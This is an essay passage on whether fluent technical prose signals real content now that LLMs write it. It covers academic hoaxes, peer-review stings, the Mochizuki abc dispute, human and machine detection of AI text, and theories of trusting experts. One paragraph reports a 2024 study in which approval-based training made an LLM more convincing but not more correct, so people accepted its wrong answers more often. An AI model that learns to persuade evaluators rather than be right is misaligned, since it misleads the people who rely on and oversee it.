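The "grievance studies" hoax of 2017 and 2018 mostly did not test whether reviewers recognise empty text. James Lindsay, Peter Boghossian and Helen Pluckrose wrote 20 papers for journals in gender studies and related fields, which had accepted seven when the hoax came out. The best known described how dogs and their owners behaved in parks in Portland, Oregon, citing nearly a thousand hours of observation that never took place. Its claims about dogs are intelligible and could be true or false. Reviewers normally assume that data are real, so accepting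 the paper shows that they trusted the authors and tolerated its conclusions. A closer test was a set of poems that the hoaxers made partly with an online generator of teenage angst. A poetry therapy journal accepted them, but Cohen's exception for suggestive writing might cover them.

### Why a successful hoax gives no error rate

We can't learn from one successful hoax how often hoaxes fail, because the failures seldom make the news. A full count of attempts is more useful, and the grievance studies hoaxers gave one. Journals accepted seven of their 20 papers, or 35 per cent, although several were still under review when they stopped. But that figure doesn't show whether the reviewers could tell good papers from bad, because the hoaxers submitted no genuine papers for comparison. If the same journals accept 35 per cent of genuine papers, acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no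 evidence that a paper is genuine. If they accept 90 per cent, the ratio is about 2.6.

A count also mixes papers that nobody read with papers that a reviewer read and misjudged:

share accepted = share not read + (share read × share of those misjudged)

The rate at which journals accept empty papers doesn't alone show how well experts recognise them. Suppose journals accept 40 per cent of the empty papers they receive. Reviewers may have left that 40 per cent unread, with the journals accepting them by default, and caught every empty paper they did read. Or they may have read everything and misjudged 40 per cent. An expert's considered opinion is extremely reliable in the first case but not in the second.

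The journalist John Bohannon partly distinguished journals that did not review a paper from those whose reviewers missed its flaws. For a 2013 report in *Science*, he sent versions of a fake paper about a cancer drug to 304 open-access journals. By the time he wrote the report, 157 had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. About 60 per cent of those 255 decisions showed no sign of peer review. Of the 106 journals that appeared to review the paper, about 70 per cent accepted it, and most of their reviews discussed only layout, formatting and language. Only 36 of the 304 submissions drew comments that recognised any of the paper's scientific problems.

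So most of the journals either didn't review the paper or reviewed it without considering the science. Bohannon's paper was flawed rather than empty. It claimed that a molecule from a lichen slows the growth of cancer cells, but its experiments couldn't support the claim. He had chosen many of the journals from a list of suspected predatory publishers, so the result is weak evidence about reviewers at good journals. He also didn't submit a sound paper for comparison.

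### Talking like a physicist

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, arranged a test in which the experts certainly read what they were judging. He had spent over thirty years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein predicted. One of these physicists set seven questions about the field, including whether a laser interferometer (a detector that compares the lengths of two long arms) could pick up a wave that made a ring of particles grow and shrink while staying circular. Collins and a gravitational wave physicist wrote answers, and nine other specialists compared the two sets without knowing who had written which. In 2006 *Nature* reported that seven were unsure which set was the physicist's and two thought Collins was the physicist.

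Collins can't do the physicists' work, such as designing a detector or deriving the shape of a wave. He and his colleague Robert Evans call what he has "interactional expertise", the ability to talk fluently and sensibly about a specialist field without being able to contribute to it. They call the ability to contribute "contributory expertise". They think people acquire interactional expertise by spending a long time in conversation with people who have contributory expertise.

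Collins and his colleagues also tested this idea with colour-blind people, who can't see some colours but have heard others talk about them all their lives. When colour-blind people pretended to have normal vision in typed conversations, judges with normal vision had great trouble picking them out. People with normal vision who pretended to be colour-blind were much easier to catch, presumably because they had spent little time hearing colour-blind people describe what they see.

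Collins's answers had content, so the nine physicists did not make a false acceptance. If they made a mistake, it was about the author. Experts can apparently see that a few short answers make sense and still be unable to tell whether the writer can do the work. Collins needed decades to become that fluent. A single test with nine judges and one unusually well-informed sociologist can't show how an ordinary outsider would have done, but it seems safe to assume that most would have given themselves away at once.

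The idea of interactional expertise also widens the choice of whom to ask. Someone who has never proved a theorem in a field but has talked to its mathematicians for years may be able to recognise an empty paper in that field.

### A proof that divided mathematicians

Mathematicians have disagreed about Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture since 2012. This is surprising because mathematics ought to be the easiest field for experts to agree in, as a proof either works or doesn't.

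The conjecture concerns equations of the form a + b = c, where the three numbers are positive whole numbers with no prime factor in common. Take every prime that divides any of them, count it once, and multiply these primes together. For 5 + 16 = 21, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and their product is 210, much larger than 21. For 5 + 27 = 32, the primes are only 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30, slightly smaller than 32. Quanta Magazine's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* (2018) mentions that the product is smaller than c in only seven of the 3,044 such equations with a and b between 1 and 100. Write P for the product. The conjecture says that, for any fixed number ε greater than zero, only finitely many of these equations satisfy

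c > P^(1 + ε)

Mochizuki, a respected number theorist at Kyoto University, posted four papers introducing his own theory, inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). They ran to more than 500 pages and relied on about 500 pages of his earlier work. The number theorist Ivan Fesenko said he had found the papers impossible to understand, and according to Scientific American's *Math Mystery*, so had the researchers whose expertise was closest to Mochizuki's. Fesenko kept studying them and became one of the theory's main defenders. In 2018 he told Quanta Magazine that between 12 and 18 mathematicians had studied the proof in depth and believed it. Brian Conrad of Stanford pointed out that everyone who vouched for it was in "Mochizuki's orbit".

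Outsiders could conclude very little from this. Perhaps only the believers understood the proof, or perhaps the doubters had stopped reading, as with Sperber's gurus. Most of the other experts, like the ICLR reviewer, could neither follow the text nor point to a mistake.

A pattern slowly emerged in where people got stuck. After Conrad wrote about a confusing 2015 conference on the theory in Oxford, three mathematicians separately emailed him to say they had followed the papers until the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third. Their failures count for much more than those of readers who got lost on the first page, because all three had shown they could follow the theory up to that point and had stopped at the same place.

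Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn was one of the three. In late 2017 he wrote publicly that he could not follow the logic after a particular figure in that proof. Until then, he told Quanta Magazine, people had talked only about how the papers felt, and "nobody was actually saying" where they stopped understanding. In March 2018 he and Jakob Stix, a specialist in Mochizuki's area, spent a week in Kyoto discussing the step with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix left convinced that there was no proof.

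Their objection is about units of measurement. Corollary 3.12 states an inequality between two quantities, and on Scholze and Stix's reading, Mochizuki measures these in different copies of the real numbers, arranged in a circle. Each copy has its own unit, with a rule for converting to the next. But if you convert a unit all the way round the circle, its final size depends on which way you went. Without consistent conversions, you can't compare the quantities. Three metres is longer than five feet, for instance, even though three is less than five. According to Scholze and Stix, if you force the units to agree, the inequality is no longer useful.

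Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had treated objects as identical that his theory keeps distinct, and that the flaw was in their simplified version. Kiran Kedlaya, who had also studied the papers closely, thought that the two had found a way the argument couldn't work, and that a correct argument would have to be subtler. Neither side persuaded the other. But mathematicians could now argue about one step without first mastering a thousand pages, and Scholze thought other number theorists could have followed the discussions in Kyoto.

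The papers still appeared in 2021, in a journal whose editor-in-chief was Mochizuki, though he took no part in the decision. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Joshi (2025), another specialist, thinks that Mochizuki was right to look for many distinct versions of ordinary arithmetic but had no adequate way to produce them. Joshi thinks his own theory provides one. Mochizuki, whose own work most mathematicians couldn't follow, had already dismissed Joshi's papers as having no meaningful mathematical content.

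In March 2026, ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA* (2026) introduced an international team that is trying to express the theory in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. Its five core members include Kedlaya and Hoshi. In July, ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) reported that many of the team's members still found it unclear how Corollary 3.12 follows from the theorem before it. They do not rule out a gap in the proof, but they have suspended judgement because the trouble might lie in their own understanding. They had this doubt even though they are specialists who had worked on the theory for more than a year, with one of Mochizuki's closest colleagues on the team.

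They agree with Scholze and Stix that the circle of measuring sticks doesn't close up, but argue that Mochizuki's strategy never needed it to, according to passages from their report quoted by a reader of Peter Woit's blog. In their reconstruction, the strategy depends entirely on a different compatibility condition, which isn't obviously false but which they can't prove. Woit (2026), in *Various and Sundry*, considers this the same gap in the same place and concludes that the journal published a proof with a hole in it. He describes this as a non-expert's opinion and says the experts he used to consult no longer want to spend time on the matter.

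Mochizuki says the logic of the disputed portion is simple. In *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026), he describes a vicious circle in which mathematicians won't study the papers until they have some confidence in them, and can't gain that confidence without studying them. He hopes Lean will break this circle. His group has written a skeleton of the code for the final part of the step, but in April it wasn't yet ready to release.

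A different proof may soon settle the conjecture. On 7 December 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague had proved it with a great deal of help from Claude, the company's LLM. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reported the next day that he had released only statements of the results, with placeholders for the proofs, which he promised soon. Even a correct proof wouldn't show who was right about Mochizuki's, since a true theorem can have a faulty proof.

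Mochizuki's papers are still not empty. Corollary 3.12 makes a real claim, an inequality that could be false, and even his critics say that much of the surrounding material is correct, if rather trivial. They dispute whether the corollary's nine-page proof contains an argument for it. Experts can take a long time to settle even that, and in this case they made little progress until somebody identified the point where they got lost.

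### Before and after the experiments

Experts can also overrate a text they understand. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si and colleagues (2025) followed up an experiment in which researchers had judged an LLM's project ideas to be more novel than those of human experts. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from either an expert or the LLM. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper on the results. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

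The reviewers scored ideas and papers out of ten. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which summarises the study, gives the average changes between the two stages.

| Measure | Change for LLM ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the experiments, the LLM's ideas scored higher than the experts' ideas for how likely they were to work, 6.00 to 4.83. After the experiments, the LLM's ideas scored 4.13 and the experts' ideas 4.78, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

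Unlike the hoaxes, this study had a comparison group. The human ideas scored almost as high in finished papers as in proposals, except on the overall score. This helps to rule out the possibility that the LLM ideas lost points only because reviewers of a finished paper can see the results, while reviewers of a proposal have to guess them. The experts seem to have been about right, on average, about ideas from people like themselves and too generous to ideas from the LLM.

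The LLM's proposals weren't empty, since people were able to carry them out, and a model newer than the 2024 one used here might do better. The result is more useful as evidence about the reviewers, who overrated the LLM's ideas even though they read the proposals carefully and worked in the right field. Better prose is unlikely to be the reason, because the researchers in the original experiment had used an LLM to put all the proposals, including the human ones, into the same style.

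## What does fluent prose show when a machine may have written it?

Outside such experiments, readers had good reason until recently to treat competent technical writing as a sign that its author had something to say.

Fluent technical prose used to be hard to fake. To write a page about bridges that read like an engineer's work, you had to know which terms belong together, which results need explaining and what an engineer would ask next. Most people who could do this had studied engineering, so they usually knew something about bridges too. Economists call this kind of evidence a costly signal. A marathon medal is evidence of fitness because unfit people find it very hard to earn one, and it would stop being evidence if anyone could buy one.

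People could always write fluent nonsense, but it took effort. Sokal had to read a good deal of cultural theory before he could parody it. SCIgen could generate nonsense computer science papers automatically, but a computer scientist who read a page of one would probably notice. With an LLM, a person can produce a page that reads well on nearly any subject without knowing anything about it.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that 90 per cent of texts with content read fluently and only 5 per cent of empty ones do. Texts with content are then 18 times as likely to read fluently as empty ones, so a reader who started with even odds should be about 95 per cent sure that a fluent text has content. If LLMs raise the share of empty texts that read fluently to 85 per cent, the ratio falls to 90 to 85, and the same reader should be only about 51 per cent sure.

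| | Texts with content that read fluently | Empty texts that read fluently | Probability of content if fluent | Probability of content if awkward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before LLMs | 90% | 5% | 95% | 10% |
| With LLMs | 90% | 85% | 51% | 40% |

Awkward prose also becomes less informative. If LLMs improved further, so that 98 per cent of empty texts read fluently, awkwardness would favour content by 10 to 2, because so few empty texts would still be awkward.

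LLMs can also raise the share of all texts that are empty, by making empty texts easier to produce. If one text in a hundred used to be empty, then on the first set of figures only about one fluent text in 1,800 was. If that share rises to one text in five, then on the second set about 19 per cent of fluent texts are empty, and the rest have content only because most texts do.

### Early warnings

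The economist Robin Hanson anticipated this in 2017, when machines still wrote badly. In a blog post called "Better Babblers", he said that his average student mostly learned which words tend to go together. These students could write passable essays, but they usually gave the wrong answer when an exam question depended on understanding how the ideas were related. Hanson expected machines to learn this sort of babble long before they could think as people do.

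Two years later Sarah Constantin read samples from GPT-2 and reported that they looked normal when she skimmed them but made little sense when she concentrated. In the best-known sample, a news story about unicorns living in the Andes, each unicorn had four horns. Constantin's post was partly about how much of their time people spend reading and talking without concentrating.

In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied the effects of training an LLM on human approval. People with limited time judged the short programs it wrote and its answers to questions about long passages. The training did not make the LLM correct more often, but people approved its wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. Nobody set out to make the LLM misleading, but the training rewarded whatever people approved of, and convincing people was easier to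 learn than being correct.

Constantin advised readers to concentrate, but this works less well now because a leading model's sentences usually still make sense when someone reads them slowly. Hanson's exam questions no longer distinguish people from machines, since LLMs can answer much harder ones. Models have also become far more accurate since Wen's experiment, partly because developers now train them on problems whose answers a computer can check as well. But a computer can't check many of the claims in a technical paper, and for those, a model's training may still depend on what people find convincing.

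### Complex writing and published papers

The best evidence on whether the link between style and quality has changed comes from preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected about 2.1 million preprints from the sites arXiv (mainly mathematics, physics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law). The latest dated from June 2024.

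To find papers written with an LLM's help, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite thousands of abstracts from 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They compared its word choices with those in the originals and used the differences to estimate how much of each later abstract an LLM had written. If the estimate was above 10 per cent, they counted the paper as LLM-assisted.

They measured how complex each abstract was by reversing a standard readability score:

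complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835

Publication in a journal or conference by June 2024 served as a stand-in for quality. More complex writing was associated with a slightly higher chance of publication among papers with no detected LLM use, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in review scores for 7,243 papers submitted to the ICLR 2024 conference.

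The abstract of the paper calls this a reversal of the relationship between complexity and quality, which is accurate but makes the effect sound larger than it is. Suppose a paper has a 50 per cent chance of publication, and its writing becomes 20 points more complex. With sentences of the same length, that means about one extra syllable every four words. The slopes that Kusumegi and colleagues give in their supplement imply these new chances of publication, with and without adjustment for a paper's field and the month it appeared:

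| Site | No LLM detected | LLM-assisted | No LLM detected, adjusted | LLM-assisted, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 52% | 46% | 51% | 49% |
| bioRxiv | 51% | 48% | 51% | 49% |
| SSRN | 54% | 48% | 53% | 49% |

After adjustment, the extra complexity changes the chance of publication by at most three percentage points. Readers could learn very little about a paper from its long words before LLMs, and that is still true. The reversal came mainly from vocabulary and was much weaker for sentence length. Promotional words were also associated with success in papers without detected LLM use and with failure in LLM-assisted ones.

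The study can't show that LLMs caused the reversal. Researchers with weak results may have relied on LLMs more heavily, or reviewers may have recognised the style and disliked it. Publication is also only a rough guide to quality, and an even rougher one to whether a paper is empty. Complexity is nearly the opposite of fluency, because a high score means a text is harder to read. The invented figures above are about prose that reads easily and competently, which this study did not measure.

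Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, came closer to measuring the effect of fluency alone. They asked GPT-3.5 to improve passages from 2022 papers on language technology, using prompts that their colleagues and students had used, such as "Please polish the following text". Twenty experts in the field rated both versions. Overall they found the polished versions more understandable and more exciting, although many expressed negative opinions of LLMs. The research in each pair of passages was the same, so the difference in ratings came from the wording. It was fair to rate a clearer passage as more understandable, but rewording an experiment doesn't make it more exciting.

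### Can readers tell who wrote a text?

Most studies suggest that readers can't recognise machine-written text, and so can't set it aside and go on trusting fluency in everything else. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell machine-made text, images or voices from human ones. Seventeen of the studies stated doubts that people could do better than chance. Average accuracy was 58 per cent for the kinds of text that assessors use to judge someone's competence, such as personal statements, essays and manuscripts. In one study, 20 experienced surgeons read full-length manuscripts in their own speciality and were right 54 per cent of the time.

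The review probably obscures how well some judges can identify machine-written text. Ramos calculates the uncertainty from the number of judges, so the results of a study with only two can never count as clearly better than chance, however many texts they get right. In one such study, two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy course identified machine-written statements with 97 and 99 per cent accuracy.

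Practice with LLMs seems to make people much better at recognising machine-written prose. *Beyond Detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which five people who regularly used LLMs for writing judged whether 300 non-fiction articles were machine-written. Their majority verdict was wrong about only one. They noticed words that LLMs use often, but also paid attention to originality, clarity and formality. Paraphrasing the articles to disguise their origin did not fool them.

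Some of the evidence that readers can't tell machine writing from human writing comes from weak tests. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people about news items and found no reliable difference between the scores for human and machine writing. But about 98 per cent of the items were machine-written, leaving very few human ones for comparison, and the LLMs were old.

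In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed 69 people with a background in machine learning abstracts of real papers in or near their own field. Each abstract was the original, the original edited by an LLM, or one that the LLM had written after reading the rest of the paper. About half of the readers had to guess which version they were reading. They were right in 35 of 98 cases, and random guessing would have been right in about 33. They identified three of the 33 abstracts written entirely by the LLM.

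The LLM was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so fooling these readers didn't require better writing than current models produce. One reader said a machine-written abstract was "written by a well educated researcher" with a clear understanding of the problem. The reader inferred knowledge from fluency, as readers long have, and was partly right, since the LLM was summarising a paper by a researcher who did understand the problem. Other readers attributed clumsy human-written sentences to an LLM, and one wondered whether the author was an LLM or just not a native English speaker.

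LLMs are now much better than most people at telling whether a machine wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a person or a machine had written each of thousands of documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97 per cent of the fully machine-written ones and mistook one of 9,687 human documents in English for a machine's work. Models had more trouble when a machine had only reworded or polished a person's text. On a smaller sample of such documents, the best model detected the machine's involvement 81 per cent of the time.

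### How a label changes the ratings

People judge the same text differently depending on who they are told wrote it. Akpinar and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues, who found that people rated identical texts much more highly when they were labeled "Human" than when they were labeled "AI". They also cite 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted others less after learning that those others had used AI.

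Their own experiment gave a different result. Readers who knew how each abstract had been written tended to give all three versions higher ratings for trustworthiness than readers who had to guess did. When comparing the versions, the informed readers chose the LLM-edited human abstract 55 per cent of the time, while the guessing readers had no clear favourite. One possible reason, judging by their comments, is that the guessing readers spent much of their effort looking for signs of a machine, while the informed readers wrote more about whether the abstract gave any results. The experiment was small, though, and most of the statistical tests compared each group's ratings with the neutral midpoint of the scale, not with the other group's ratings.

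People may also infer who wrote a text from how much they believe it. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants correctly identified machine-written news 59 per cent of the time when it was false, but only 45 per cent when it was true. They may have thought machines were unreliable and so attributed believable news to people.

### Origin and content

Knowing who wrote a text doesn't settle whether it says anything. People have written empty texts, and LLMs have written texts with content, such as the abstracts in Akpinar's experiment. Desai and colleagues ask separately who chose the words and who had the ideas, but neither answer shows whether the text makes a claim. The two answers can differ, as when a person dictates an argument for an LLM to write up, or retells in their own words a story that an LLM invented.

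Software may have produced the line "Route 12 leaves at 9.40" in a bus timetable without anyone at the bus company composing it. We still know exactly what would make the line false, and the company is responsible if the bus leaves at 9.30.

Whether an LLM helped write a text can still be evidence about its content, but it is weak evidence if good authors use LLMs too. Many do, as the title of *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) indicates. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), an analysis of 69,209 health informatics articles, suggests that using an LLM to help with the writing does not by itself mark a paper as poor or unserious.

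Kusumegi and colleagues' adjusted figures are consistent with this. If an arXiv paper without detected LLM use has a 50 per cent chance of publication and a complexity score in the middle of the range they plot, a similar LLM-assisted paper would have about a 47 per cent chance. On the other two sites, the two papers would have about the same chance.

### Do a machine's words mean anything?

A philosopher might object that a machine's text can't have content because the machine doesn't mean anything by it. The earlier example of ants tracing a sentence about Peano in the sand is based on one in Hilary Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). Putnam imagined an ant whose trail happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and doesn't intend to draw anyone, so Putnam concluded that it had not drawn him, and that resemblance alone doesn't make a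 picture or a word stand for something.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar case about language models in 2020, arguing that a system trained only on the form of language could not learn meaning. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the islanders' messages and starts to send plausible replies. When one islander asks how to use sticks to fight off a bear, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words with actual sticks or bears. Current LLMs can give sensible advice about the bear, which weakens the example, though a defender could reply that the advice can be useful without meaning anything to the machine.

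In "Do Language Models' Words Refer?" (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen used another of Putnam's ideas to defend the view that a language model's words can refer to things. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he still meant elms, because he had learned the word from a community in which some people can tell the difference. So a speaker can talk about a thing without knowing much about it or ever having encountered it. An LLM learned the name "Peano" from texts by people who were talking about Peano, whereas the ants have no such connection with him. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether an LLM belongs to our community of speakers in the right way, which may depend on whether it can intend to use words as we do.

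In "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that an LLM's sentences, whether true or false, are bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, because the LLM produces likely text without concern for whether it is true. They prefer "bullshit" to "hallucination", the usual word for an LLM's errors, because the LLM isn't trying to perceive anything.

Their paper drew several replies, including David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan's "Cut the crap" (2025). One possible objection is that only something capable of caring about the truth can be indifferent to it. A stopped clock has no concern for the time, but we don't accuse it of bullshitting. Hicks, Humphries and Slater have a partial answer. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing, from "soft" bullshit, which doesn't, and they are confident only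 that ChatGPT produces the soft kind. But soft bullshit is a much less serious charge, and it may apply to the clock too.

LLMs are also probably less insensitive to truth than the argument suggests. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues described earlier, the probabilities that LLMs assigned to their own answers were a fairly good guide to which ones were right. Developers have since trained models to get checkable problems right. An LLM's output depends on the truth more than a bullshitter's would, though that doesn't show that the LLM cares about the truth.

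An outsider doesn't have to settle these disputes. Bullshit in Frankfurt's sense can be true and clear, so even if LLMs produce it, that doesn't show their text is empty. And if an LLM can't mean anything by its words, the person who publishes them can, like the company that publishes the timetable. A paper whose human author never understood it is a harder case. That person is responsible for the paper but may be unable to say what it claims. Whether it has content then depends on whether someone else can work out its claims from the words and how the field normally uses them.

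### Dismissing a text because a machine wrote it

Readers who ignore everything a machine has written, because fluent prose now takes little effort to produce, would wrongly dismiss many papers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 papers in a thousand are empty, and that authors used LLMs to write 90 per cent of the empty papers and 70 per cent of the others. Someone who rejected every LLM-written paper would discard 90 empty ones and 630 with content, so seven out of eight dismissals would be mistakes.

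Some of those mistakes would harm researchers who had good results but needed help with the English. In Kusumegi and colleagues' data, researchers posted more papers after they began to use LLMs, and the increase was largest among people with Asian names at Asian institutions, between 38 and 89 per cent depending on the site. Some of the extra papers may be poor, but good prose was always an unfair test for researchers working in a second language, and LLMs have made it easier for them to pass.

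Readers can also be wrong about whether AI wrote a text. Desai and colleagues recount that in May 2026 people accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine for this. The author was later cleared of misconduct.

A rule against machine-written papers can make sense without any claim that they are empty. NeurIPS (2026), a large machine learning conference, required submissions to its position paper track to be substantially human-written. Its organisers said that machine-written text is "often slick" but can stray far from what the authors intended. That is a good reason for the rule when a paper argues for its authors' opinion, because readers want to know that the authors hold it. The authors' intent matters much less in a proof, because it doesn't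 affect whether the proof is valid.

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding" (2026) reports the result, and OpenAI published the proof on 26 October with a version in Lean that a computer can check. The proof implies the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room a needle needs to turn round, in every dimension. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. Calling this proof empty because a machine wrote it would be a false dismissal.

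## Can a reader judge the author instead of the text?

A reader who can learn little from a paper's prose can still ask whether the person who signed it knows the subject. This problem is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether someone who knows no medicine could tell a real doctor from an impostor.

### Trusting people you can't check

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) that we often have to trust people whose reasons we couldn't follow even if they explained them, and that it is rational to do so. Scientists do this too, and one of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have carried out the whole experiment alone. In a later paper he called such trust blind.

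Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought this too pessimistic, because people who can't check a claim may still be able to check whoever makes it. Suppose you are resting in a parked car with your eyes closed while somebody nearby describes the passing cars. You have some reason to believe the descriptions. If you open your eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded, you lose that reason, even if you haven't looked at any of the cars.

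Some philosophers think we may believe what people tell us without knowing anything about them, unless we have a reason not to. Tyler Burge defends such a principle, but only for claims that are "intelligible" to the hearer, so it is little help with a paper the reader can't follow.

Goldman imagines a novice who must choose between two apparent experts who disagree. An outsider is in a similar position when an author says a paper makes sense and a critic says it doesn't. The novice can consider the experts' arguments, what they stand to gain, how often they have been right before, whether other experts agree with them, and how qualified assessors rate them, including through degrees and other credentials.

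Novices usually can't judge the arguments directly, but they may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman counts this as indirect evidence because the novice is drawing a conclusion about the speaker, not following the argument. It is unreliable, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can sound better informed than they are.

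Agreement among experts counts as evidence only to the extent that they made up their own minds. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer praises 80 per cent of papers with content and 20 per cent of empty ones, so that the reviewer's praise has a likelihood ratio of 4. If an equally good reviewer reads the paper independently and also praises it, the combined ratio is 4 × 4, or 16. But if the second reviewer always repeats the first one's opinion, the repetition has a ratio of 1, and the total stays at 4. Goldman's example of such repetition is a guru whose followers would have agreed whatever the guru said.

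Goldman is most hopeful about track records. A novice can't assess an astronomer's calculation of when the next eclipse will happen, but anyone can see whether it happens when predicted. Someone who has often been right about things novices can eventually check has earned some trust on things they can't check.

Elizabeth Anderson was more optimistic in "Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony" (2011). She argued that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web could work out whom to trust about climate change. They can check whether a person has scientific training and does research in the field. They can look for signs of dishonesty, such as hidden conflicts of interest or misquoted opponents. They can also check whether the person submits work to peer review and answers criticism instead of repeating refuted claims. Then they can find out whether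 the best-qualified people agree.

Anderson's criteria suit a question that thousands of specialists have studied for decades. There is no consensus about most new papers, because hardly anyone has read them. Seeing whether someone has answered a criticism can also take expertise. The criteria would not have settled the dispute over Mochizuki's proof, where both sides had excellent credentials and each thought the other had missed the point.

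### Fields where only experts can find the experts

Track records help only if a novice can see some of the results. Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* discusses fields where this isn't possible. You can test a mechanic by seeing whether your car starts. Although you can't test an aeronautical engineer's calculations, planes rarely fall down, so you have reason to trust the field and the licences it gives its members. But in fields such as number theory and particle physics, outsiders can't tell good results from bad. Nguyen admits to being unable to tell a good proof in number theory from "mechanically generated garbage".

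Particle physics is still connected to something outsiders can observe, because nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can tell whether a reactor works. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if it has neither a test that outsiders can use nor a connection to a field with such a test. His most likely examples are morality and aesthetics. Even if no field is a perfect island, some come close. Nguyen suggests the term "cognitive swamp" for those whose tests are obscure and whose connections are hard to follow, such as high-end finance before the mortgage crash.

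Some philosophers have concluded that expert advice is useless on a cognitive island, because the novices who need it can't find it. Nguyen thinks that people with some competence can still use it to find better advisers. But people with poor judgement may choose bad advisers and end up with worse judgement. A reader who admires an author whose writing says nothing, for example, is likely to consult that author's other admirers.

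Banks and phones depend on cryptography every day, which gives outsiders some reason to trust the field. It is little evidence about GaugeZKP, though, because no bank uses it. To decide whether to trust a particular paper, an outsider has to rely on the field's conferences and journals, and these help only if their reviewers can tell which papers deserve trust.

### What is left when a machine may have written the text

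An author who submits a machine-written paper without understanding it is like the man in the blindfold, except that someone may be telling him what to say through an earpiece. His descriptions may be accurate if that person can see the road, but his own eyesight and past success at recognising cars are no longer much help in deciding whether to believe them.

Written arguments have lost most of their value as a sign of expertise. An author who doesn't understand an objection can ask an LLM for a reply and will usually get one that sounds relevant, so Anderson's advice to see whether people answer their critics is less useful now. A live conversation is still informative if the author has to answer without help.

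Agreement among other experts is still good evidence if they have read the paper and formed their own opinions. Outsiders can't assume this when detection software classes about a fifth of a conference's reviews as entirely machine-written. Two reviewers who paste a paper into the same LLM may be little more independent than two followers who repeat a guru's opinion.

A doctorate still shows that a person could once do a certain kind of work, but it is evidence about a paper only if that person did the work or checked it. Writing a technical paper used to take enough time to limit how many an expert could sign, and the expert had to think about each one. Now that AI can write the text, a well-qualified author can sign papers without having read them.

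Investigating an author's interests seldom helps an outsider tell one author from another, because almost every academic benefits from publishing. Those interests are as easy to investigate as before, and the temptation to publish empty work has grown because producing a paper now takes so little work.

Track records are harder to interpret. An author's papers from 2019 show what they could do without an LLM, but those from 2026 may be partly an LLM's work. ICLR applies a crude track-record test for its 2027 conference. People who have never published at a major conference in AI or a related field may submit only one paper, while everyone else may submit up to 20. This should limit mass submissions by unknown authors, but it restricts honest newcomers just as much. LLMs have track records too, and a model that has proved many theorems deserves some trust on the next one. But an outsider seldom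 knows which model an author used or how carefully anyone checked its output.

In most of these cases we can learn as much about the author as before, but we can infer less about the paper from it. In response, some reviewers have adopted the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*. They decline to review papers whose prose seems mostly machine-generated, because they have less reason to assume that the claims reflect the authors' judgement. They accept that prose is an imperfect guide to the authors' involvement, and they want conferences and journals to find a better one before asking for reviews.

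### Asking authors about their own papers

The most direct alternative to judging the text is to talk to its authors. In August 2026, Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and an editor-in-chief of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), informally picked ten submissions that the journal was about to reject without review and invited their authors to a conversation. 机器之心's Chinese news report *AI代写论文露馅？* ("Are AI-Written Papers Giving Themselves Away?", 2026) describes what happened.

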